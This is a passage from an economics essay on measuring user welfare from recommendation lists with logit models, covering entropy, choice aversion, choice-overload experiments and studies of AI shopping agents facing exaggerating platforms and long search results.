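Estimates of what people gain from the range of goods sold online depend heavily on how the model treats similar items. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied three categories of books on China's largest shopping platform. The number of distinct editions rose from 167,116 in 2015 to 330,597 in 2019. They estimated that the gain from the added variety was 1.21 times what customers spent on these books in 2019 and about 40 times the gain from lower prices.

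They used a constant elasticity of substitution model rather than a logit model, but Ackerberg and Rysman note that this type of model has the same lack of crowding. The result is very sensitive to how easily buyers switch between books. In a simpler version with one elasticity for all books, the gain is 0.55 times spending if the elasticity is 2.2 and 2.76 times if it is 1.4.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also count each seller's listing as a separate product, and in 2019 the average edition had about four listings. They argue that sellers differ in service, pictures and free gifts, and they find that buyers don't treat the listings as perfect substitutes. But this means an old book from a new seller counts as a new product, and only 4% of the 2019 listings had existed in 2015. The calculation also subtracts for listings that disappeared, which partly offsets this.

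The gains from online variety also depend on what local shops stock. Quan and Williams (2018), in *Product variety, across‐market demand heterogeneity, and the value of online retail*, take into account that tastes differ from place to place and that local shops already stock much of what people nearby want. Their estimate of these gains is 45% lower than those of earlier studies.

Books written with AI provide a newer test. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, report that the number of new books on Amazon nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that a detector flagged AI text in more than half of the 2025 releases. Using a nested logit model, they compare the value of all new releases with that of the human-written ones alone. The AI books raised consumer surplus by less than 1% in 2023 and by about 7% in 2025. The gain is small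 relative to the number of new titles because most AI books had very few readers.

Reimers and Waldfogel suggested in the January 2026 version of their paper that AI could eventually raise the surplus from books by a quarter to a half, but in the abstract of the latest version they call the gain only modest. As with the Medicare plans, a nested logit comparison with fixed scores could only have shown a gain, even if every AI book were a near-copy of an existing one.

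## Deciding whether random shocks count as welfare

Ana and Ben use the same video app and see the same three videos, A, B and C, with scores of 1, 2 and 3. Each watches A on 9% of evenings, B on 24% and C on 67%, as the logit model predicts at β = 1. Ana watches A when she is in the mood for it, so on those evenings it is the best video for her. Ben would always enjoy C most. He watches A only by mistake, when his thumb slips or the thumbnail misleads him.

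Under the *taste reading*, which fits Ana, the shocks are part of what the user enjoys, so the average benefit from the list is the logsum, 3.408. Under the *error reading*, which fits Ben, the shocks affect which video the user picks but not how good it is, so the average benefit is mean-score welfare, 2.575. The app's log of choices looks the same for both users.

### The difference is entropy

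The exact gap between the two measures follows from the logit formula. Take the logarithm of P(i), multiply by β and rearrange:

β log S = vᵢ − β log P(i)

The left-hand side is the logsum, and the equation holds for every item on the list. Multiply each item's equation by P(i) and add them up. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the result is

β log S = Σ P(i)vᵢ − β Σ P(i) log P(i)

The first term on the right is mean-score welfare, and the second is β times the entropy of the choice probabilities. Welfare includes the entropy term as a benefit under the taste reading and omits it under the error reading.

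The term −β log P(i) is item i's average shock on the evenings when the user picks it, so this average is larger for items the user picks less often. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that expected utility is also the sum of mean-score welfare and the chosen item's average shock under other shock distributions, even if the shocks are correlated. They call this average shock a generalized entropy.

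Entropy can't exceed log n, so the two measures differ by at most β log n. With five items and β = 0.1, as in many of the simulations of competing creators, the gap is at most 0.16. With A, B and C at β = 10, the gap is 10.95 out of a logsum of 13.02.

The readings also differ in how randomness affects welfare. If β rises while the scores stay fixed, the logsum rises at a rate equal to the entropy of the choice probabilities, but mean-score welfare falls because the user picks good items less reliably. For A, B and C, it falls from 2.58 to 2.07 when β goes from 1 to 10.

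In a third account, users make mistakes but decide how hard to try to avoid them. Suppose a user doesn't know which video is which and has to make an effort to find out. This effort lowers the user's net benefit by β for each unit by which it reduces the entropy of the choice. Matejka and McKay showed in 2015 that such a user's choices follow a version of the logit formula. If A, B and C are equally likely to be in any order, the user watches videos with an average score of 2.575, and subtracting 0.266 for the effort of finding them leaves a net benefit of 2.309.

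In this account, habits bias the estimated scores. If a user picks one kind of video twice as often as another over all evenings, the first kind's estimated score is 0.69β too high relative to the second's, so even mean-score welfare is wrong when computed from estimated scores. Changing the shock distribution doesn't settle which account is right, because Fosgerau and colleagues prove that every random utility model in a very broad class has a costly-information counterpart with the same choice probabilities.

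### When an added item lowers the average

Let m be the mean-score welfare of a list, and let p be the probability that the user picks a new item with score x. Under the logit model, the new item takes its share from the old ones in proportion to their probabilities. The average score on the other evenings is therefore still m, and the new overall average is (1 − p)m + px. The change is

p(x − m)

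Because p is positive, the new item raises mean-score welfare only if its score is above the current mean. Zheng and colleagues prove the same formula in their paper on competing platforms. The table applies the formula to video D (score 0) and video E (score 2.5).

| List | Logsum | Mean-score welfare | β × entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3.408 | 2.575 | 0.832 |
| A, B, C, D | 3.440 | 2.493 | 0.948 |
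| A, B, C, E | 3.747 | 2.554 | 1.193 |

Adding E lowers mean-score welfare even though E is better than two of the three videos already on the list, because it also draws the user away from C. Improving a poor video can lower mean-score welfare for the same reason. If A's score rises from 1 to 1.1, the logsum rises by 0.009 but mean-score welfare falls by 0.005, because more users now pick A by mistake. This happens whenever an item's score is more than β below the mean.

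Taken literally, the error reading implies that the best list has one item. C alone gives a mean-score welfare of 3, and adding any video with a lower score reduces it. A platform would need perfectly accurate scores to act on this, and it would learn nothing from showing one video about whether its scores were right.

The readings also differ on long lists. Zheng and colleagues consider items whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the list grows, the best item's value approaches 1 and the logsum rises without limit, but mean-score welfare levels off at 0.90 if β is 0.1 and at 0.58 if β is 1.

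### When the platform makes the random choice

Yao and colleagues have used both measures. They count the shocks in their 2023 paper on top-K lists, but define welfare as the expected score of the item the user receives in their 2024 paper on optimising user welfare. The choice probabilities have the same form in both papers.

The change doesn't mean that they came to see users' choices as mistakes. In the 2023 model, β describes the user's own decisions, but in the 2024 model it is a setting controlled by the platform, which picks one of the top K items at random. A platform that draws at random can't match the user's mood, so the shock of the item it draws averages zero. Expected utility therefore equals mean-score welfare whether the shocks are real moods or mistakes.

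Using the logsum here would lead to the absurd advice that the platform should pick as randomly as possible, because the logsum rises with β.

Yao and colleagues find an indirect use for randomness. One of their methods raises β for users with little content that suits them, so that more creators reach those users and notice the demand. In simulations, this increased total welfare over time but widened the gap between well-served and poorly served groups. Drawing from a longer list for those users worked better, with every group gaining in the synthetic data.

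### An AI agent choosing between platforms

Zheng and colleagues also leave shocks out of welfare. In their model, each user has an AI agent that asks several competing platforms for a recommendation and picks one. Each platform offers an item with a true value r between 0 and 1 and reports its relevance as

r + λ(1 − r)

where λ is the platform's level of exaggeration. At λ = 0 the report is honest, and at λ = 1 every item appears perfect. The agent subtracts a correction from each platform's report, based on how much that platform has overstated in the past, and then chooses by the logit rule. It learns an item's true value only after the user has consumed it. It then moves that platform's correction part of the way, by a fraction η, towards the latest overstatement. The user's benefit is the true value of the chosen item. The platform earns the same amount.

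Without corrections, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims the maximum, because a platform that claims less is picked less often. All the reports are then identical, so the agent picks at random. Suppose three platforms offer items worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, with β = 0.1. Moving from honest reports to maximal claims lowers the user's average payoff from 0.89 to 0.50, but raises the logsum computed from the reports from 0.90 to 1.11.

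Corrections take time to learn, and more platforms mean more to learn. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a user whose original platform always offers items worth c. One new platform offers items worth 1, and all the others offer items worth nothing. Every platform claims the maximum, and one purchase is enough to reveal a platform's exaggeration in full. With n platforms, the user's average benefit over the first n/2 requests is at most

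2(1 + c)/n

If c is 0.5 and there are 32 platforms, this is 0.094 over the first 16 requests, compared with 0.5 from staying put. Even after the agent finds the best platform, it remains just as likely to pick any platform it hasn't tried. The result is specific to this way of choosing, and an agent that stuck with the best platform it had found could avoid much of the loss.

Over a longer period, the user is better protected. Zheng and colleagues prove that after T requests per user,

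average gain over the original platform ≥ G − nΨ/T − δ/(2β)

Here G is the gain if the agent knew every item's true value but still chose by the logit rule. The term nΨ/T is the loss from learning, where Ψ depends on β and η and is 13.4 in the main experiments. The last term accounts for changes in exaggeration, where δ is the most that any platform's overstatement to a user can vary over time. A platform can exaggerate heavily without weakening the guarantee if it does so consistently, because the agent learns to subtract the excess. But at β = 0.1, a δ of just 0.1 lowers the guarantee by 0.5.

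In a test market with 16 platforms, the formula guarantees a benefit after 1,465 requests per user, or about four years at one request a day. The guarantee takes 357 requests with four platforms and 3,034 with 32. These figures are conservative. In a simulation with 16 platforms, users benefited on average after 128 requests.

The main simulations had 128 users and 4,096 rounds. One set used synthetic items, and another used 2,048 musical instruments and accessories from Amazon, which the researchers sorted into virtual platforms. An item's value was its similarity to what the user was looking for. The table shows the average gain or loss relative to the original platform, with 16 platforms and β = 0.1.

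| Platforms' behaviour | Synthetic, no corrections | Synthetic, corrections | Amazon, no corrections | Amazon, corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed exaggeration | −0.007 | 0.055 | −0.013 | −0.008 |
| Always claim the maximum | −0.062 | 0.030 | −0.016 | −0.009 |
| Learn what pays | −0.039 | 0.048 | −0.014 | −0.008 |

Corrections helped in every case, but in the Amazon market they didn't make users better off than on their original platform. Even with corrections, when platforms learned what was profitable, about a third of users in the synthetic market and about two thirds in the Amazon market were worse off.

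In the Amazon market, the best item on offer was worth only 0.039 more than the original platform's item. Random choice left the user 0.046 worse off even when the agent knew the true values, so exaggeration wasn't the main problem. Lowering β to 0.03 made the average gain positive, at 0.006, though the margin of error still included zero.

Treating the shocks as tastes would reverse this result. The logsum is never below the value of the best item, so with accurate reports users would gain at least 0.039. Even when every platform claims the maximum and there are no corrections, the entropy term adds 0.1 × log 16, or 0.277, which turns the Amazon loss of 0.016 into a gain of 0.261. Counting that gain would make sense if the agent somehow knew what the user was in the mood for. If its choices are random for reasons unrelated to the user, Zheng and colleagues are right to leave the shocks out.

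### Evidence from repeated choices

When users choose for themselves, a platform could test for slips by offering the same list twice in one evening, before anything has played. If Ana's mood lasts all evening, she makes the same choice both times. If Ben's slips are independent, he repeats his choice only 51% of the time. But a misleading thumbnail could lead him to the same mistake twice, so consistent choices rule out independent slips but not every kind of error.

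Inconsistent answers are also hard to interpret. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people the same questions several times, sometimes in a row and with a warning that the question would repeat. A large majority still gave varying answers. Tastes are unlikely to change that quickly, but the answers needn't be mistakes either. *Deliberately Stochastic* describes a third possibility, that people vary their answers on purpose. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, show that someone unsure of their own tastes might do this as a hedge.

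In a newer experiment, Adeney (2026) found that less than 15% of observations fitted a preference for deliberately mixing two lotteries, while about 75% fitted random choice. Moods probably matter less for lotteries than for films, so the result may not apply to a video platform.

Repeated choices also help to show who benefits from a change. McFadden (2017), in *Foundations of Welfare Economics and Product Market Applications*, works through a $20 cut in the price of a tablet computer. With large shocks, existing buyers gain $19.96 each if shocks stay the same after the cut, but $11.69 if everyone draws new ones. The average gain over the whole population is almost the same in both cases, at $9.73 and $9.93. Data with a single choice per person can't show which figure for existing buyers is right.

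Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki show that data on choices over time can distinguish lasting tastes from learning, which data from a single point in time can't. Response times may also help separate preference from noise. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) cites work showing that they can do so under certain conditions.

### Evidence from ratings

Ratings after watching offer a sharper test. If the shocks are tastes, people who chose A enjoy A as much, on average, as people who chose C enjoy C, because the expected utility of the chosen video is 3.408 whichever one it is. If the shocks are errors, people who chose C enjoy their video 2 points more than people who chose A enjoy theirs.

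To put ratings on the same scale as scores, the platform can first play A or C to randomly selected users. Suppose C gets one more star than A when the platform assigns the videos at random, but only 0.3 stars more when users choose for themselves. If the enjoyable part of a shock is a fixed share s of the whole, then 1 − s is 0.3 and s is 0.7. The user's welfare is

mean-score welfare + s × β × entropy

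or 3.158 for the list of A, B and C. By this formula, adding D helps only if s is above about 0.72, while adding E helps if s is above 0.06. A platform may therefore be able to decide about many additions without knowing s precisely.

Ratings are flawed too, because many users never leave one and those who do may rate a video kindly because they chose it. The ratings in the Amazon study also show that similarity scores can be a poor measure of enjoyment. Zheng and colleagues found that the correlation between their similarity measure and real ratings was 0.10 in one small sample and −0.19 in another. When they replaced similarity with predicted ratings, the average gain from the AI agent became positive, at 0.009 with corrections and platforms that learned. But the predictions were no more accurate than ones based only on each user's generosity and each product's popularity.

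### Evidence from choices between lists

Ana would want D on her list, since it adds 0.033 to her expected benefit. If Ben knew about his mistakes, he would want to remove D, because it lowers his by 0.083. As Fudenberg and colleagues point out, choices from lists can't show whether a person prefers longer ones. To find that out, the platform would have to let users choose between lists, for example by offering a button that hides some of the videos.

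Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, tested Ahn and Sarver's theory of anticipated tastes with people who chose between work contracts and then decided how much work to do. Forty-eight percent of participants strictly preferred a more flexible contract. Participants who would pay to include an option were also more likely to use it, as the taste reading predicts. But this kind of test detects only errors that people expect to make. If Ben doesn't know that thumbnails mislead him, he will still ask for a long list.

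### The case for each reading

The taste reading is most convincing when people choose for themselves from a few options they understand. What someone wants to watch varies from evening to evening, and no platform can observe all the reasons. The taste reading also respects people's own judgement. McFadden argues that when people are well informed and can insure against bad outcomes, there is a good case for judging policies by the preferences behind their choices. If a regulator promised to compensate people for every disappointing purchase, they might choose less carefully.

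McFadden is cautious about the shocks, describing them as "approximation elements added for convenience", and advises analysts to reduce the shocks' role if they substantially affect the results. On a video platform, that means using better data on time of day, recent viewing and other signs of mood. If the shocks are real tastes, such data should predict some of them and shrink β. If β doesn't shrink, that proves little, because the platform may lack the right data.

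The error reading is more convincing when options are complicated, labels mislead or users barely look before choosing. Even then, it can understate the harm. Under the logit model, a 55–45 split between two insurance plans implies that their scores differ by only 0.2β, so picking the worse plan looks almost harmless. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that people may split this way because the plans are hard to compare, even if one is much better. Mean-score welfare is therefore not a safe lower limit on actual welfare.

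An analyst who can identify a particular error can correct for it and still count the remaining shocks as tastes. Train (2015), in *Welfare calculations in discrete choice models when anticipated and experienced attributes differ*, explains how to do this in cases such as false advertising. Suppose a misleading thumbnail makes A's score look like 3 when it is 1. The logsum of the apparent scores is 3.862, but users pick A 42.2% of the time and then get 2 points less than they expected. Their welfare is 3.862 − 0.845, or 3.017, compared with 3.408 under an honest thumbnail. The misleading thumbnail lowers users' average welfare by 0.390, although the uncorrected logsum rises by 0.454.

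## Allowing for the cost of longer lists

Looking through a list takes time and effort, even for a user whose shocks are real tastes. Neither the logsum nor mean-score welfare subtracts anything for this. With a hundred videos instead of three, a user may spend ten minutes comparing trailers, settle for something worse, or give up and close the app.

### A penalty on length

Fudenberg and Strzalecki allow for such costs by adding one term to the logit model. With β = 1, a list of n items is worth

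log S − κ log n

where S is the sum of the exponentials of the scores and κ is the user's *choice aversion*. At κ = 0 this is the ordinary logsum.

An added item with choice probability p raises the logsum by −log(1 − p), but it also raises the penalty by κ log((n + 1)/n). It helps only if the first amount is larger, which means

p > 1 − (n/(n + 1))^κ

On a long list, the right-hand side is close to κ/(n + 1), so the new item has to attract roughly κ times an equal share of the choices. The table shows what this requires of a fourth video when the list already has A, B and C, with scores of 1, 2 and 3.

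| κ | Choice probability needed | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | Any |
| 0.1 | 2.8% | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 13.4% | 1.54 |
| 1 | 25.0% | 2.31 |
| 2 | 43.8% | 3.16 |

Video D, with a score of 0 and a choice probability of 3.2%, helps only if κ is below about 0.11. Video E, with a score of 2.5, helps if κ is below 1.18.

A list of n items, each with value v, is worth v + (1 − κ) log n. If κ is between 0 and 1, adding an equally good item raises the list's value, and so does adding one that is somewhat worse. If κ = 1, adding an equally good item leaves the value unchanged. Fudenberg and Strzalecki suggest that a user with κ = 1 may worry about picking a bad item by accident, or that the effort of considering another option may exactly cancel the benefit of another random draw. If κ is above 1, adding an equally good item lowers the value, and only a sufficiently better one raises it.

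For a single user, the best list of any given length still consists of the highest-scoring items, so the platform only has to compare lengths. Choosing from A, B, C and D, it should offer all four if κ is below 0.11, A, B and C if κ is between 0.11 and 0.23, B and C if κ is between 0.23 and 0.45, and only C above that. When many users share a list, the 63% guarantee for greedy selection no longer applies, because the measure is neither monotone nor submodular. Each added item increases the penalty by less than the one before, with the second adding 0.69κ and the fourth only 0.29κ.

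### Choices between lists

The penalty is the same whichever item the user picks, so it cancels out of the choice probabilities. Any record of choices from lists therefore fits κ = 0 and κ = 2 equally well.

Choices between lists do depend on κ. Suppose a user can have a list with one video or a list with two, all equally good, and will pick from it a moment later. If the choice between the lists also follows the logit model, the user takes the longer one with probability

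2^(1 − κ) / (1 + 2^(1 − κ))

This is 67% at κ = 0, 59% at κ = 0.5, 50% at κ = 1 and 33% at κ = 2.

In the earlier magazine example, a reader who would skip one issue in ten will subscribe more often than not when κ is above 0.15, because subscribing avoids a decision about each issue.

When a user prefers to decide is also evidence about κ. In this model, a user with κ = 0 enjoys choosing and wants to do it early, while a user with κ of 1 or more puts it off. Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no data on how common each combination of preferences about list length and decision timing is.

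When drivers choose a road, they also choose which roads will be available at its far end, so road networks provide data on something close to a choice between lists. Knies, Lorca and Melo (2021), in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, apply the penalty at every junction, estimate κ from GPS records, and report that drivers show choice aversion. If κ is positive, a new road can make drivers worse off even without congestion.

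However, the same term also corrects for overlap between routes. Suppose there are three equally good routes, two of which share a road until it forks. As with the red and blue buses, the model with κ = 0 predicts that a third of drivers take each route. With κ = 1, it predicts that half take the separate route and a quarter take each branch of the fork, which is more realistic. A positive estimate of κ could therefore come from overlapping routes rather than a dislike of choosing. The same doubt arises with lists of products, because a correction for crowding can have exactly the same formula.

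### Costly attention

A penalty on length charges for every item, including those the user could easily ignore. In the earlier account of costly information, the user pays only for learning how good the items are. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, give this formula for the choice probabilities:

P(i) = Q(i) exp(vᵢ/β) / Σₖ Q(k) exp(vₖ/β)

Here β is the cost of information, and Q(i) is the probability that the user picks item i, averaged over all the scores the items might have. The value of the list is the average of β log Σ Q(k) exp(vₖ/β) over those same scores, and the user chooses the Qs to maximize it.

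A duplicate that the user recognises as one adds nothing to the list's value, because the sum stays the same however the user splits the original's Q between the two copies. But with the length penalty at κ = 1, adding a copy of C to the list of A, B and C still raises the list's value, and adding a copy of A lowers it by 0.201.

When attention is costly, a longer list can harm the user only if they can't tell which item is new. A user who can identify the new item can set its Q to 0 and choose as before, so the list is worth at least as much as it was. For A, B and C in random order, every Q is 1/3, so the earlier value of 2.309 is log(S/3), which is also the value under the length penalty with κ = 1. Shuffling D in among them lowers the value to 2.054. If the platform instead puts D in a separate row that the user knows to be weaker, the user can skip the row and lose nothing.

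### Leaving because the choice is hard

In the ordinary logit model, each added item makes the user less likely to close the app. Gerasimou (2020), in *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit*, changes this by raising every logit probability to a power p greater than 1:

P(i) = ( exp(vᵢ/β) / S )^p

The probabilities now add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the user picks nothing. When p = 2, the user in effect goes through the list twice and watches a video only if it wins both times. With A, B and C, the same video wins both times on 51% of evenings, so the user watches nothing on the other 49%. Adding D raises the share of evenings with nothing watched to 52%.

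A better item can instead lower the chance of leaving. With p = 2, it does so only if it makes the logit probabilities more concentrated. A fourth video would need a score above 4.14, more than a point higher than C's. Gerasimou's example shows both effects. The exponentials of the scores are 10 and 0.1 for the first two options, and 2% of people choose neither. Adding a third option at 9.9, close to the first, raises the share who choose nothing to 50%. Adding a fourth at 100, clearly the best, lowers it to 29%.

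The model assumes that people always accept an option when it is the only one, so it can't describe a user who closes the app because nothing appeals. It also needs a separate assumption about the value of leaving with nothing. In a market where firms compete on price and quality, Gerasimou sets that value to 0 and multiplies each product's quality-to-price ratio by the probability that the consumer buys it. With p = 1.1, his formula puts consumer welfare at 0.33 with two firms, 0.40 with six and 0.38 with twenty. More competition raises quality at first, but eventually so many consumers leave without buying, because of the growing number of identical products, that welfare falls. With p = 2, welfare falls from the third firm onwards.

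### Fewer purchases

The best-known evidence for *choice overload*, the idea that people do worse with more options, is an experiment Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. A tasting display in a grocery store offered either 6 jams or 24. According to OpenJDM's *Option Paralysis*, a textbook chapter, 30% of visitors to the small display bought a jam, compared with 3% of visitors to the large one. The large display attracted more shoppers, so some of the gap could reflect differences in who stopped.

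Power logit can produce this result. No random utility model with fixed scores can, because an extra jam can only lower the probability of buying none. Adding choice aversion can't produce it either, because κ has no effect on choices from a given list.

But the result doesn't show that shoppers were worse off with 24 jams. Someone who left without one may have saved money or bought one the following week. An analyst who fitted a separate logit model to each display could easily draw the wrong conclusion. With β = 1 and buying nothing as the outside option, the logsum would fall from 0.36 to 0.03, because the analyst would be counting hesitation as dislike of the jams.

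Later experiments gave mixed results. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (Dean, Ravindran and Stoye, 2022) summarises two reviews. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues reviewed 63 experiments and found an average effect of zero, with a lot of variation. In 2015, Alexander Chernev and colleagues reviewed 99 experiments and found that overload is more likely when the decision is difficult (for example, because time is short), when the options are hard to compare, when people are unsure what they want, and when they aren't set on buying anything. They also noted that people buy more often when one option clearly beats the others, as power logit predicts.

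Dean and colleagues argue that the usual comparison misses a lot of overload. They start from a 12% chance of buying from the six jams, a figure that apparently counts everyone who passed the display. If liking one jam is unrelated to liking another, 24 jams are like four separate sets of six, and about 40% of people should buy. If only 20% did, the usual comparison would show no overload, because 20% is more than 12%, even though half of the expected buyers would be missing. An average effect of zero therefore doesn't rule out substantial overload.

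In other studies, people report how they feel. In *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024), participants picked a favourite from 4 to 24 pictures of mugs, and those with 24 reported much more overload and confusion than those with 4. These are real drawbacks, but people may accept them in return for a better mug. According to AcaWiki's *When Choice is Demotivating*, Iyengar and Lepper found that people enjoyed choosing a chocolate from 30 more than from 6.

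In 2010, Dirk Bollen and colleagues compared lists of 5 film recommendations with lists of 20. The longer lists of good films were more attractive but harder to choose from, and people weren't reliably more satisfied with the film they picked. This is evidence that the benefit of variety can level off sooner than the logsum implies, but it doesn't show that the extra films did harm.

### Worse choices

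To contradict the monotonicity of welfare, a study has to show that people end up with something worse. Iyengar and Lepper's essay experiment comes closer to this than their jam experiment. Students could write an essay for extra credit, choosing from either 6 or 30 topics. Those with 6 topics were more likely to write one, and their essays were better. Essay quality is at least a measure of how well the choice turned out, though it isn't the same as the student's welfare.

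Dean and colleagues used options with known values. Each was a sum written in words, such as "four minus two minus one plus seven", and paid 50 cents per point. Participants could always keep a preselected default of 7 points. Of the twelve sums, one was worth 10 points, one 8, one 7 and the other nine less than 7. Each of the 1,832 participants saw the full set once, along with nine short lists of one or two sums.

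Participants kept the 7-point default 22% of the time with the full set of sums, and 9% or 10% of the time when the only alternative was the 8-point or the 10-point sum. Adding the other sums therefore made people more than twice as likely to keep the default. The average across all short lists was 71%, which makes the longer list appear to help, but most short lists contained nothing better than the default.

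The published counts also show that the extra options cost people money. When the 10-point sum was the only alternative, average earnings were 9.69 points. With all twelve sums, the average would have been only 9.33 even if everyone who left the default had found the best sum. The loss was therefore at least 0.36 points, or 18 cents, not counting the effort of the extra arithmetic. A random utility model can't explain this loss. Dean and colleagues deliberately chose a task that was likely to cause overload, so although the result shows that a longer list can lower welfare, it doesn't show that this usually happens.

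Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, found no statistical support for overload in a similar experiment. They collected 12,297 choices from 2,135 people, covering every possible list from a set of five lotteries. A safe default of 12 tokens was always available. They made the lotteries harder to understand by replacing each prize with an arithmetic problem of one, three or five steps.

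People took the default more often when the arithmetic was harder, but generally less often when the list was longer. In one of the paper's regressions, list length had the opposite effect for the two harder versions. Dean and colleagues suggest that overload may not have appeared because the default was obviously worse than the lotteries. In their own experiment, the default was better than most of the alternatives.

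Even without overload, many people chose badly. Aguiar and colleagues explain the data with a model of *limited consideration*, in which a person notices only some of the options and picks the best of those. They estimate that 24% of people may have missed a better option with the hardest arithmetic, 17% with the medium version and 4% with the easiest. A longer list can make people more likely to pick something but also more likely to overlook the best item, so a platform can't conclude that users are better off because fewer of them leave without choosing.

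Longer lists can also hurt users who let an AI agent choose for them. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which AI assistants ordered meals or hired contractors for customers, and other AI agents represented the businesses. A customer's welfare was the value of the order minus its price, and an order that lacked a required dish or amenity had no value.

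The researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market, which had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Total welfare fell by 4.3% when the assistants ran on GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, even though the assistants could have ignored the extra 97 results.

Most of the assistants contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses filled up the assistants' working memory and produced poor early offers, which the assistants tended to accept. In their tests, responding first gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality. An assistant that compared all the offers before buying would avoid part of the problem.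 The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants.

### Testing list length on a platform

A platform can test its own lists by randomly assigning users to different lengths, such as 5, 10 and 20 videos. The shorter lists should be subsets of the longest one, with several versions at each shorter length. If the platform tries only one short list and that list lacks the best video, the long list will look good even if it overwhelms people. There are too many short lists to test them all, since 20 videos give 210 possible lists of just one or two. The platform should therefore pick a few in advance, including one with the videos it expects to be most popular.

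The next step is to compare how often users leave without watching anything. Under any random utility model, the rate for the long list can't be higher than the rate for *any* of the short lists it contains. The long list should therefore be compared with the short list that has the lowest rate, not with the average. With many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. A simple correction is to multiply each p-value by the number of comparisons.

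A stricter test combines the results from several short lists. Dean and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to three videos. Suppose 20% of users watch something when offered any one of the videos, and 40% do when offered any two. Then no user likes more than one of them, so at least 60% should watch something when offered all three. If only 50% do, the data pass the simple comparison, because 50% is more than 40%, but no random utility model can fit them.

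To find out whether users are better off, the platform also needs to ask them about each visit, including visits that end without a video. Suppose that with 5 videos, 80% of users watch one and rate it 4.0 stars on average, and with 20 videos, 70% watch one and rate it 4.3. The longer list has the higher average rating, but over all visits it is better only if users value leaving without a video at more than 1.9 stars. The platform should also record how long users spend choosing, since the ratings may not reflect that time.

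Some users can then choose the length themselves, with neither option selected in advance. If the logsum for 20 videos is 0.9 higher than for 5, with β = 1, and closing the app counts as one of the options, then

κ = (0.9 − log odds of choosing the long list) / log(21/6)

If users split evenly between the two lists, κ is 0.72, and if 60% choose the short list, it is 1.04. The estimate assumes that users know roughly what each list contains and how tiring it will be, so it is better to ask people who have already used both.

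The platform should break down the results by whether the user has a clear favourite on the list, because the same 20 videos may be easy for one person to choose from and exhausting for another. If the long list does worse, the platform can try moving the weaker videos behind a "show more" button before removing them. Users who enjoy browsing can still find them, and everyone else can ignore them with almost no effort.
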